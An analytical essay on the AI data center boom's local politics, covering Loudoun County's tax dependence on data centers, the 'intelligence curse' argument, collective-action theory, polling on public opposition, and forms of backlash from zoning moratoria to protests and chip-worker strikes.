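Loudoun County, in Virginia's suburbs of Washington, has roughly 450,000 people and is probably the nearest American equivalent of an oil state in the data center boom. It claims the highest concentration of data centers in the world, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). Royal Examiner's *As Virginia Officials Weigh Data Center Pushback, Report Details Industry’s Public Service Funding* reports that the county expects data centers to bring in $1.3 billion in taxes in 2027. That is nearly $2,900 per resident, about four times what Microsoft pays per resident in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin.

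The industry's share of revenue has risen quickly. Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group, gives the 2017 and 2024 figures in its *Finance Work Group Report on County Budget* (2023) and the 2027 figure in its *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). The county administrator, Tim Hemstreet, gave the 2026 figure when presenting that year's budget, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure* (2025).

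| Budget year | Data centers' share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14% | General fund revenue |
| 2024 | 33% | General fund revenue |
| 2026 | 38% | General fund revenue |
| 2027 | 45% | Local taxes |

The rise from 38 to 45 percent is partly a change of definition, because the general fund also includes money that does not come from local taxes. The growth is still real, since data centers account for 69 percent of the increase in taxes in the 2027 budget. They also need few public services. According to a presentation from the Central Pines Regional Council in North Carolina, a data center costs the county about 4 cents in services for every dollar it pays in tax. Most businesses cost about 25 cents, and homes cost about as much as they pay.

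Loudoun has used much of the money to hold down residents' taxes. Its real estate tax rate fell from $1.285 per $100 of assessed value in the 2012 budget year to $0.805 in 2026. Buddy Rizer, the county's economic development director, calculates in *Workloads Watts Where They Land* (2025) that the lower rate saves the owner of an average home, valued at $735,800, about $3,531 a year. That figure probably exaggerates the data centers' contribution, because local governments often lower tax rates when home values rise.

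Neighboring areas offer a better comparison. According to the Central Pines presentation, Loudoun's rate is about 25 percent lower than theirs, which implies a saving of about $2,000 a year on the same home. Bills can still go up when the rate doesn't. The county kept its rate at $0.805 in the 2027 budget but expected the average homeowner to pay $141 more because home values had risen, Blue Ridge Leader reported. The county cut its vehicle tax to offset the increase.

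Much of the revenue comes from a separate tax on the computers, at $4.15 per $100 of value, and it shrinks quickly as they lose value. If a company installs $1 billion of equipment, the county values it at 50 percent of its cost in the first year and 10 percent in the fifth, so the tax falls from $20.75 million to $4.15 million. To keep its income, the county needs companies to replace their equipment or build more data centers, much as an oil state needs new wells. Marketplace reports that Loudoun has had to keep approving data centers for this reason.

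The timing of those purchases is also hard to predict. Loudoun once overestimated its revenue because grid problems had delayed equipment upgrades, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. In 2023 the county created a reserve to cover such shortfalls, and its proposed 2026 budget added $47.7 million to it, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. That addition is less than two weeks of the data center revenue the county expects in 2027.

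According to the same proposal, each cent on the real estate tax rate raises $17.3 million a year, which gives a rough measure of the county's dependence. To replace $1.3 billion, Loudoun would have to raise the rate by about 75 cents, nearly doubling it from $0.805 to about $1.56. The average homeowner would pay about $5,500 more a year. A retired teacher told Marketplace that stopping the data centers would be worth paying up to $1,500 more a year in property tax. If everyone accepted the same percentage increase, it would replace a little over a quarter of the $1.3 billion.

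### Whether Loudoun's officials can still say no

Financial dependence becomes a resource curse if the need for money leads officials to approve what residents oppose. Legally Sociable's *An American county on track to have 60% of revenue come from data centers* (2026) quotes a speaker who believes this is already happening in Loudoun County. The speaker compares Loudoun to oil-dependent Alaska and mentions a warning from county staff that data centers could provide 60 percent of the county's revenue.

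The county's record partly supports this view. *Data Centers in Loudoun*, by the Piedmont Environmental Council, an advocacy group critical of the industry, recounts that an official classified data centers as "office parks" in 2000. For the next 25 years, companies could build them in many places without a public hearing. In the past decade, the county board also approved 38 rezonings explicitly for data centers. More recently, the county supported extending the state's sales tax exemption for them, which costs the state far more than it costs Loudoun, which collects the property tax. While state lawmakers debated the exemption, Rizer pointed out that data center revenue had helped build 32 schools, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*.

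But officials have become stricter as the county's dependence has grown, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In March 2025 the board ended automatic approval. In October 2026 Amazon dropped a project that residents and elected officials had fought (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). On November 17 the board voted to pause new applications. Reports differ on whether the pause is for 10 months (Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*) or 12 (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). A county supervisor, Juli Briskman, said residents had been "begging us to do something", according to Royal Examiner.

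Nearby Prince William County acted similarly. Its proposed 2027 budget relied on data centers for about 28 percent of general fund tax revenue (Potomac Local, 2026), but in July 2026 its board voted unanimously against a plan for data centers on almost 2,000 acres (WTOP News, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*, 2026).

Loudoun's pause is a weaker test than it seems, because it has not yet cost the county much. Data centers there already cover 53 million square feet, and companies are developing another 44 million, according to SWVA Today, so revenue could keep growing for years without new applications. A proposal to put an expiration date on 23 older projects would have cost the county more. In September the board delayed a vote on it and asked for legal advice, while industry supporters warned of a court battle, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun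 County delays vote on proposal*.

Loudoun therefore depends heavily on data centers, but its officials still respond to voters. The board will face a harder choice when the existing projects are complete and the equipment is losing value, because it will have to raise taxes, cut services or approve more data centers.

### The "intelligence curse"

Drago and Laine apply the rentier-state argument to whole countries. They expect companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any job a person can. Employers would then stop needing workers, and governments would tax AI companies instead of wages. Schools, roads and health care would no longer pay for themselves by making people more productive, so governments would lose an important reason to provide them. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse".

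Drago and Laine expect the AI version of the resource curse to be worse than the oil version. An oil state still needs some people to run the oil fields, the army and the bureaucracy, and it has to prepare for the day the oil runs out. AI and robots could eventually do those jobs, and AI does not run out. They also answer the objection that people will always want human teachers. Parents might still want them, but parents without wages could not pay them, and the government would gain nothing from paying them.

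A simple test of their argument is how much of a government's revenue comes from AI companies. They compare oil's share of state revenue in Saudi Arabia (75 percent) and Norway (about 30 percent) with the share from all corporate taxes in the average OECD country (11.5 percent in 2022). The United States is far from becoming a rentier state by this measure. In fiscal year 2024, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 11 percent. Even if AI companies had paid half of all corporate income tax, they would have supplied between 5 and 6 percent of federal revenue. This leaves out the income tax that employees and investors pay on their gains from AI shares.

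A building boom does not raise corporate tax revenue much at first, because federal law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. In *Position*, a paper in favor of taxing AI use, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out that multinational technology companies can also move patents and other intangible assets to low-tax countries.

Irwin and colleagues use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show what could change. If α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise, the most a government can collect from taxes on labor, as a share of GDP, is

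(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε = 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of GDP when capital receives 40 percent of income. It falls to 18 percent when capital receives 80 percent, and to 5 percent when capital receives 95 percent. If AI replaces most workers, a government will therefore have to find other revenue. Irwin and colleagues warn both that governments could run out of money and that they could stop needing their citizens, but these dangers arise under opposite conditions. A government that collects less from wages and little from AI is poor and still needs its taxpayers. It becomes a rentier state only if it succeeds in taxing AI.

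Another objection is that democratic governments already spend heavily on people who produce little revenue. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve retired people, take up about a third of the US federal budget. Retired people get this money without having to be productive because they vote in large numbers. Drago and Laine would reply that workers still pay for these programs, and that AI could also weaken citizens' power to resist a government. But they count voting among the reasons that powerful people care about everyone else, and they cite research in which countries that were fairly democratic before finding oil avoided its political harm. Their prediction for democracies therefore depends on elections losing their influence over the government as well as on workers losing their jobs.

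The curse also requires someone to keep the rent. Oil is scarce, and a field that is cheap to run can earn large profits for decades. But if AI companies compete hard enough, prices will fall and users will get much of the gain. Drago and Laine expect a few companies to control the most capable systems and charge the rest of the economy for using them. That is possible, but it is separate from the claim that AI will replace workers.

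### What citizens can still withhold

Rentier-state theory fits awkwardly with the argument that AI causes a backlash because its gains and costs resemble those of a resource boom. In a classic rentier state, people keep quiet because they pay little tax, receive benefits or fear the police. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their own area, including 48 percent who strongly opposed it. If AI had already produced the political resource curse, there should be less opposition, or at least officials should have less need to respond to it.

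One reason for the difference is that the boom has not given most Americans the bargain that oil states offer. They still pay taxes, and in some regions data centers have also raised their electricity costs. An electricity bill, like a tax, is hard to avoid, so Paler's results suggest that it should make people more watchful. But this explanation is incomplete, because Loudoun's residents did get lower tax rates and new schools, and many still object to having humming buildings near their homes.

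Mining regions may be a better comparison than quiet oil states. Menon and Rodgers cite research linking minerals to armed conflict in Africa, and other research showing that pollution from gold mines reduced farm output in Ghana. Hearings in Virginia are far less serious than armed conflict, but a resource can anger the people who live near it even where the national government has little to fear from them.

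The legal scholar Stephen Holmes argues in *The AI curse* (2026) that democracy has lasted partly because the powerful needed ordinary people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. AI could weaken ordinary people's position just by making the powerful depend on them less, even if it didn't make them useless. But AI companies still need land, water, electricity and local permission. On this view, the backlash is possible because communities can withhold that permission, which gives them some bargaining power even if the companies hardly need their labor.

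This power has limits. In Saline Township, Michigan, local officials rejected a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and won a settlement that let the project go ahead, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*. Holmes adds that a determined government could seize land, override local zoning or use emergency powers over the grid. A company can also try to build in another county, although data centers that need to be near users or fiber-optic cables have fewer possible sites.

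The power to approve or refuse a data center also lies with the people who live near it, while many of those who pay higher electricity bills because of it live elsewhere. Loudoun's board can refuse a data center that would raise electricity costs across PJM, the regional grid, but a family in Ohio can't vote in that board's elections. The family has to persuade state officials, utility regulators or Congress, over a charge that may be only a few dollars a month.

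## Why people who each lose a little organize anyway

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, and that large groups whose members each have little to gain are the least likely to organize. By his reasoning, a family with a few dollars a month at stake will usually do nothing about it.

Besides having a small stake, each family can leave the work of persuading regulators to others, a problem economists call free riding. If regulators lower everyone's electricity charge, the family benefits whether or not it helped.

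Take the invented example in which 25 million households each pay $60 a year and five companies each save $300 million. Suppose that $100 worth of someone's time raises the chance of ending the charge by one in a million. The expected gain from the first year alone is

$60 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00006 for the household that makes the effort

$1.5 billion ÷ 1,000,000 = $1,500 for all the households together

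The households as a group gain 15 times what the effort costs, but whoever makes it gets back less than a hundredth of a cent. A company that spends $100 to raise its own chances by the same amount gets back $300.

Olson allowed for exceptions. In a small group, one member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign. A large group can offer "selective incentives", which go only to people who take part, such as insurance for union members.

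### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that organized interests always win. In the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test the theory that industries "capture" their regulators, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. He then developed his own theory, which sorts policies by whether few or many people benefit and whether few or many bear the costs. Three of the examples below come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, and Social Security is a standard example.

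| | Few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Few people pay** | Interest group politics: organized groups fight each other (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse the public against an organized minority (closing loopholes) |
| **Many people pay** | Client politics: the beneficiaries usually get their way quietly (river and harbor projects) | Majoritarian politics: the general public decides (Social Security) |

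A data center whose grid costs fall on all of a utility's customers is a case of client politics, because the company has a strong reason to lobby and the customers have little reason to resist. Gustavsson (1980) emphasizes in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson classified changes in policy, so a proposal to make the company pay for its own power lines belongs in a different category. Many people would gain a little and one company would lose a lot, so Wilson's theory predicts that the proposal will fail unless a politician or campaigner takes it up.

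Local governments in 445 counties had adopted 603 moratoria and other restrictions on data centers by October 2026, 534 of them that year, according to *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026). Voters also took the restrictive side in all 42 local ballot questions that Miklian identified in November. Both theories would have led us to expect easy victories for the AI industry.

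### What the polls measure

Polls show how many people might sign a petition or change their vote once somebody else has done the organizing. Polls alone do not contradict Olson, because telling a pollster that you oppose data centers takes almost no effort.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports one of the highest levels of opposition to local data centers, at 71 percent. In the same March 2026 survey, only 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49 percent in a survey that ended in March to 61 percent in the summer.

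Other polls show much less opposition. Supporters outnumbered opponents in a Harvard and MIT poll, covered in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026), and in a survey by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, covered in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The table also includes the survey in University of Virginia, National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) and one by the consulting firm Public First and a technology think tank, described in Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026).

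| Poll | Date | Sample | Location in the question | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT | November 2025 | 1,000 people | In your area | 32% | 40% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | US adults | In your area | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup | March 2–18, 2026 | US adults | In your area, for AI | 71% | About 25% |
| Milltown Partners | May 10–20, 2026 | 6,872 registered voters | Near your home | 34% | 38% |
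| National Security Institute | June 2026 | About 3,200 adults | In your local area, for AI | 65% | Under 20% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adult citizens | In your area | 61% | 14% |
| Public First | Reported September 2026 | US adults | In your community | 46% | 26% |

Question wording explains some of the spread. The Gallup and University of Virginia questions mention AI. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents chose neither side, while hardly anyone did in Gallup's poll. Many opinions are also loosely held. In a March 2026 survey of 2,187 people, *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) found that 45 percent were unsure about a national ban. About 10 percent supported both a ban at some level of government and a data center in their own county.

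The increase in opposition is more certain than its level. Annenberg recorded a 12-point rise in four months. Opposition in Heatmap's polls rose from just over 4 in 10 in the fall of 2025 to more than 7 in 10, according to its *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium*.

### Neighbors who lose a lot

Some of a data center's harms, such as noise and traffic, are concentrated on its neighbors. The neighbors are few, can find each other easily, and each have a strong reason to act. Olson's theory predicts that such people will organize, and Wilson would class their fight with the developer as interest group politics.

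In *What can history teach us about data center resistance?*, Zweifel-Keegan describes how residents organize against data centers. They discover a project late, start a Facebook group, pack the zoning hearings and demand a moratorium. If officials refuse, the residents search land records and utility filings for grounds to sue, or they try recalls and ballot measures. Then they share what they learned with other towns. Zweifel-Keegan compares them to Minnesota farmers in the 1970s who fought a high-voltage power line that crossed their land and brought them no benefit. Some farmers eventually shot out thousands of insulators and toppled transmission towers.

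The timing of local restrictions supports this explanation. Miklian finds that a county's monthly chance of adopting its first restriction, about 0.1 percent across the whole sample, rises by 1.76 percentage points in the six months that begin with a project's announcement, but by only 0.38 points in the six months after that. Neighbors also have an unusual advantage over the company, because its threat to build elsewhere can frighten officials who want the investment but not residents who want the project gone.

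Local gains can weaken the opposition. Miklian cites research on fracking in New York, where residents were more likely to win a local ban if few landowners in town stood to earn from gas leases. A data center typically benefits the few owners who sell land for it and employs hardly anyone else nearby.

Of the 445 counties with restrictions, 256 had no recorded project. Some may have reacted to a project in a neighboring county, and others were preparing for one. A town can also organize more easily after another has done so, because it can copy an ordinance and call people who have already won. When a county shared an opposition group with a distant county that had just acted, it adopted its first restriction in 14 of 202 county-months, or about 7 percent. After Miklian adjusts for state, month and other differences, the estimated effect falls to 1.4 percentage points and is no longer statistically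 significant.

The polls also show many opponents who are not neighbors. Only 8 percent of the opponents in Milltown's survey knew of a data center near their home. But *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026) reports that 38 percent of Americans live within 5 miles of one, so many people probably live near a data center without knowing it. It also finds that people who live near one have much the same views as everyone else. This is weak evidence about the neighbors of new AI campuses, because 87 percent of existing data centers are in urban areas, where a building can go unnoticed, while 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas, where a large campus is much more noticeable.

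### Three ways to lose $60 a year

Neighbors can start a campaign, but other people need a reason to join. Electricity bills may be one, because people notice them more than most other costs of the AI boom.

Suppose that AI costs three families $60 a year each:

- The Browns pay $5 more a month for electricity.
- The Garcias buy a laptop every three years and pay $180 more for it.
- The Lees take out a $300,000 mortgage at an interest rate 0.02 percentage points higher than it would have been.

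The Browns are the most likely to blame AI. They have to buy electricity every month, and they can compare each bill with last year's. Their utility usually needs a regulator's permission to raise prices, which gives reporters a public hearing to cover. They may also know of a large data center that uses the electricity, which the county could have refused to approve.

The Garcias' new laptop differs from their old one, so they can only guess what it should have cost. They could just as well blame tariffs or general inflation. The Lees are unlikely to notice anything, because their interest rate also depends on the Federal Reserve, government borrowing and their own credit history. If their rate rose by 0.05 percentage points, the increase Rindels and Mericle estimated for corporate borrowing, they would pay $150 more a year. That is two and a half times the Browns' cost, but the Lees would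 probably still not connect it with AI.

People may therefore get angry about the cost they can see rather than the largest one. They may also blame AI for a cost increase that had other causes, as many increases before 2025 probably did.

Even so, more people blame higher bills on utility profits than on data centers. In a survey from March 16 to 22, 2026, three-quarters of adults said their home energy costs had gone up in recent years, according to Pew Research Center's *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills* (2026). When Pew asked about the causes, 64 percent called "utility companies wanting to make more money" a major reason, 43 percent said the same of data centers using more energy, and 40 percent said the same of the cost of the grid. Utility profits also came first in a November 2025 Consumer Reports survey of 2,146 adults.

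### Do electricity bills explain the opposition?

Many people expect a data center to raise their bills. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), a survey of 1,000 people, 59 percent said higher energy or water prices would be on their mind if someone proposed one nearby, while only 27 percent mentioned jobs. Awareness seems to matter too. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026), a January survey of 8,512 adults, found that 67 percent of those who had heard a lot about data centers considered them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little.

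But people with these expectations are not much more likely to oppose data centers. In Gallup's survey, 73 percent of people who worried about the availability and affordability of energy opposed a local data center, compared with 65 percent of those who did not worry. The gap was much wider for concern about the environment, with 78 percent of those who worried opposed, compared with 52 percent of those who did not.

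The political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the Harvard and MIT poll, found something similar. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. That relationship weakened by about half once Ansolabehere accounted for their views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026).

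That result is weaker evidence against the bill explanation than it seems. "Quality of life" is so broad that it may capture a person's overall opinion of the project, including its effect on the family budget. Two-thirds of Ansolabehere's respondents also expected higher electricity prices. A belief that most people share can't explain why some of them support data centers and others oppose them, although it may make everyone a little less favorable. The poll also took place in November 2025, before most of the rise in opposition.

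### Politicians who take up the cause

Wilson's entrepreneurial politics is another way around free riding. A politician who campaigns against data centers does the organizing and, if the campaign succeeds, wins an office they don't have to share. Voters only have to vote, which many of them would have done anyway.

Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes candidates attacking their opponents over data centers. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran an ad calling the Republican senator Jon Husted the "face of data centers". Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, moved from supporting data centers to restricting them after his Republican opponent criticized him as too friendly to technology companies. Candidates risk little by opposing data centers because most voters with an opinion in either party oppose them too. In an August 2026 Heatmap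 poll, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 percentage points among Republicans and 75 among Democrats, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

Politicians probably joined the backlash more than they started it. Opposition was already high in Gallup's March survey, months before the fall campaign. Politicians' ads may have increased it since then, for example by leading voters who had never thought about data centers to blame them for high electricity bills.

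### Anger at technology companies and AI

Milltown attributes opposition to data centers mainly to "broader concerns about AI, Big Tech, and economic fairness", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026). Brookings calls data centers a "convenient proxy" for these debates. Ordinary people can attend a zoning hearing, but they can't vote on whether a company releases a new AI model.

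The blogger Andy Masley disputes that people oppose data centers to punish technology companies. If they did, he argues, they should dislike the companies and their other buildings too. But in polls he cites, only 5 percent of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7 percent of Microsoft and 8 percent of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are among the most popular buildings that pollsters ask about. Masley thinks most opponents mean what they say about water, power and land, and that years of alarming and sometimes false news stories convinced them. One widely repeated claim was that data centers had raised electricity bills by 267 percent, but that figure was for a wholesale price at a single location.

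Opponents' explanations mostly support Masley. When Gallup asked them in April to explain why in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18 percent each for water and energy. About one in five mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic harm such as higher utility bills. Masley calculates from Gallup's categories that 14 to 27 percent mentioned AI. In the University of Virginia survey, "water" and "power" were the most common words among both Republican and Democratic opponents.

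Annenberg's results also make attitudes toward AI an unlikely cause of the recent increase in opposition to local data centers. That opposition rose by 12 points, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country stayed at about 39 percent. People who use AI often were more optimistic about it than nonusers, but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60 percent versus 64 percent). General unease about AI could still explain why people were receptive to bad news about data centers.

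Masley also suggests that attacking a common enemy together is fun. If so, protest offers one of Olson's selective incentives, since only people who take part enjoy it.

### Jobs, secrecy, the environment and outside money

In Annenberg's summer survey, people who expected AI to harm employment outnumbered those who expected it to help by 46 percentage points. Fear for jobs could turn people against AI even if the gains were evenly spread and nobody's electricity bill had changed. But few opponents of data centers give it as their reason, and two-thirds of the supporters in Gallup's survey cited economic benefits, mostly jobs.

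Distrust of officials and companies has more support in what people write unprompted. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centers. Resource use made up 43 percent of the arguments against the centers, and contested or secretive decisions about where to build them made up 34 percent. Reddit users are not typical Americans, but no pollster had suggested the topic to them. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey of 2,202 registered voters for an advocacy group, found that 77 percent were concerned about deals made without public input, but the question encouraged agreement by describing these deals as "sidelining voters who deserve a say". A secret deal can anger people even when its terms are fair, so more openness might reduce this grievance without changing who gains or loses.

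Environmental beliefs have the strongest link to opposition in Gallup's data. This partly fits the argument about diffuse costs, because polluted air and scarce water also affect many people who gain nothing. But someone who objects to a data center's water use may be just as unhappy if the company pays generously for it.

Better information might change some minds, but the evidence is poor. The Rainey Center told voters that many data centers reuse their cooling water for up to 10 years, and 37 percent said this made them more supportive, while 6 percent said it made them less supportive. The survey had no comparison group, and a person who becomes "more supportive" may still be opposed. Masley cited this result as a 31-point jump in support and later retracted the claim.

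Outside money could solve the free-rider problem, because a rich donor can pay organizers whom residents would never pay. The American Energy Institute claims that foreign billionaires have given the movement more than $39 million, and its chief executive denies that the opposition is purely local, according to The Center Square's *Data center opposition more important than competition with China*. That total doesn't show how much money reached local campaigns or whether they would have happened anyway. Miklian identified 110 projects that faced a local restriction within six months of being announced. For 39 of them, there is no record of opposition action in the county before officials acted. Records of local activism are incomplete, but paid organizers are unlikely to explain most of those 39 cases.

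### Evidence that could separate the causes

If electricity bills were the main cause of opposition, it should have grown fastest where PJM's capacity price raised bills starting in June 2025, and slowest where utilities own their power plants. Gallup's regional results allow only a rough check. Opposition was 76 percent in the Midwest, 75 percent in the South, 68 percent in the East and 63 percent in the West. Most of the South lies outside PJM, so the pattern doesn't match the price increase well. A proper test would follow the same people over time and compare customers of neighboring utilities.

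The University of Virginia researchers also asked 2,642 people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, enough to cover a $60 yearly charge for 167 years, and 22 percent wanted more than $1 million or would not change their minds for any amount. People may exaggerate when no real money is involved, but most of them evidently objected to more than a slightly higher bill.

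If AI were the main cause, people should accept the same building more readily when it serves some other purpose. The University of Virginia team ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. Its report, the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), concludes that people judge the other facilities by their pros and cons but judge data centers by what they think of the AI industry. Ansolabehere had concluded the opposite, that people judge data centers much as they judge other industrial projects. Opinion may have changed in the months between the two studies. Comparing different buildings also can't fully isolate the effect of AI, because a warehouse uses far less power than a data center.

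An experiment in Germany varied the costs more directly. In *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, Heering and Voeten used a conjoint design, asking people to evaluate invented data center projects that varied at random in features such as their effect on electricity prices, their source of energy and the nationality of their operator. Germans strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this effect was large even compared with that of a substantial increase in electricity prices. So people may care who runs a data center as well as what it costs them. But nationality can matter because of security or national pride, and the experiment did not vary the operator's profit.

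Researchers could test whether unequal gains provoke opposition by describing the same AI data center to all participants and randomly varying two facts: whether it adds $5 a month to local electricity bills, and whether the profits go to a large technology company or to the town's residents. If people mind only the charge, it should matter little who gets the profits. If they resent paying for someone else's gain, the same $5 should provoke more opposition when the company gets the profits. If they object mainly to the noise, the water use or AI, most should still oppose the project when it adds nothing to their bills and residents get the profits.

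## What counts as backlash, and the forms it has taken

A backlash is an organized effort to stop or reverse a development, so unpopularity alone does not count as one. Someone who tells a pollster they dislike data centers joins a backlash only by acting with others. Lobbying is also organized, but it usually seeks better terms. Bakery owners who ask regulators to charge data centers more for electricity, for example, may not object to data centers that cover their own costs.

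Ordinary local opposition is to one building. People who fight a data center behind their homes might also fight a warehouse there, and many would lose interest if the developer moved to the next county. Their objection becomes part of a backlash when they oppose data centers in general. In June 2026, for example, Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data center in a neighboring Minnesota town. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted one in August without having received any proposal, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

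Some political scientists define backlash more strictly. In *Conceptualising Backlash Politics* (2020), Karen Alter and Michael Zürn reserve the word for movements that want to return to an earlier state, go beyond the usual goals or tactics of politics, and have entered mainstream debate. Opposition to data centers has entered mainstream debate, but it meets the other two conditions only in part. Most opponents want to stop new data centers rather than return to a world without AI, and speaking at a zoning hearing is an ordinary political tactic.

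Opponents of AI have so far relied mostly on withholding local permission, but voters can also reject candidates, workers can strike, and customers can stop buying.

### Permission to build

Many of the published figures on blocked and delayed projects come from Data Center Watch, a research project of 10a Labs, which Fortune describes as an AI security consultancy. Its researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media. It sells its detailed reports on political risk, so it has some reason to emphasize the risk.

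Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, defines a project as "blocked" if local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. A project is "delayed" if opposition, a lawsuit or a longer review has disrupted its schedule but the developer is still trying to build. The report covers about two years up to March 2025, and later totals are much larger.

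| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Opposition groups identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | Dozens | $152–156 billion | 396 |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The 2025 figure is a range because Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives both totals. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* calls the first quarter of 2026 the largest on record, and Fortune reports that the number of active groups more than doubled that quarter. In the next quarter, the value of affected projects fell by almost half and the number of groups rose by only 10, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*.

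The first report lists the individual projects behind its totals. Of the $18 billion in blocked projects, $14 billion was a single proposal near Phoenix by the developer Tract. Residents opposed the rezoning it needed, and Tract withdrew it in May 2024. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project nearby, this time with the mayor's support. In Virginia, the developer DC Blox withdrew a $500 million proposal and three months later proposed a smaller building on the same site.

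The total for delayed projects has similar problems. One Virginia project, the PW Digital Gateway, accounts for $24.7 billion of the $46 billion. Local governments had already approved two others, but Data Center Watch counted them as delayed because they needed further permits or a new substation. The dollar figures are a poor measure of lost investment because they are announced values, and much of the money may be spent later or somewhere else.

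Opposition is also rarely the only obstacle. Data Center Watch warns that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since projects also depend on power supply, regulation and the market. Opponents win less often than some figures suggest. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* found that 66 percent of the projects it tracked had been blocked or delayed, but all 30 of those projects already faced protests.

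The climate company Relae uses a narrower measure, counting only projects that stopped because of community opposition. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion. Relae and Data Center Watch both counted many more disrupted projects in 2026 than in the same part of 2025, though Data Center Watch's dollar total for the second quarter was lower than a year earlier.

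Local opposition can succeed quickly. In Peculiar, Missouri, the group "Don't Dump Data in Peculiar" organized against a $1.5 billion data center project in 2024. The town's aldermen sent the plan back for reconsideration in August, and by mid-October the town had removed data centers from the uses its zoning code allowed.

### Protests, strikes and boycotts

Protesters warn officials and companies that people may later withhold something they need, though the protest itself withholds nothing. In October 2026, opponents rallied outside New York's City Hall before a council committee hearing, and others protested against a CoreWeave data center outside the municipal building in Kenilworth, New Jersey.

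Online petitions reach more people but put less pressure on each official. One petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot. People can sign from anywhere, so a county official may reasonably ask how many signers live in the county.

Workers have more power in chip factories than in data centers, because data centers employ so few people once they are built. Workers at the South Korean chip maker Samsung have argued with management for years about bonuses, which the company capped at half of annual salary. In July 2024 the largest union held the first strike in Samsung's history and said that more than 6,500 people took part. The workers wanted higher pay and a clearer formula for bonuses, after the chip division lost money in 2023 and paid no bonuses for that year.

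The AI boom then raised the stakes. In September 2025, Samsung's rival SK Hynix agreed with its union to abolish its own limit and put 10 percent of operating profit into bonuses. For a chip maker with 34,000 employees and an operating profit of 40 trillion won, that would be

10 percent × 40 trillion won ÷ 34,000 ≈ 118 million won per employee

or roughly $80,000. Samsung's unions responded by attacking their own company's bonus formula as outdated.

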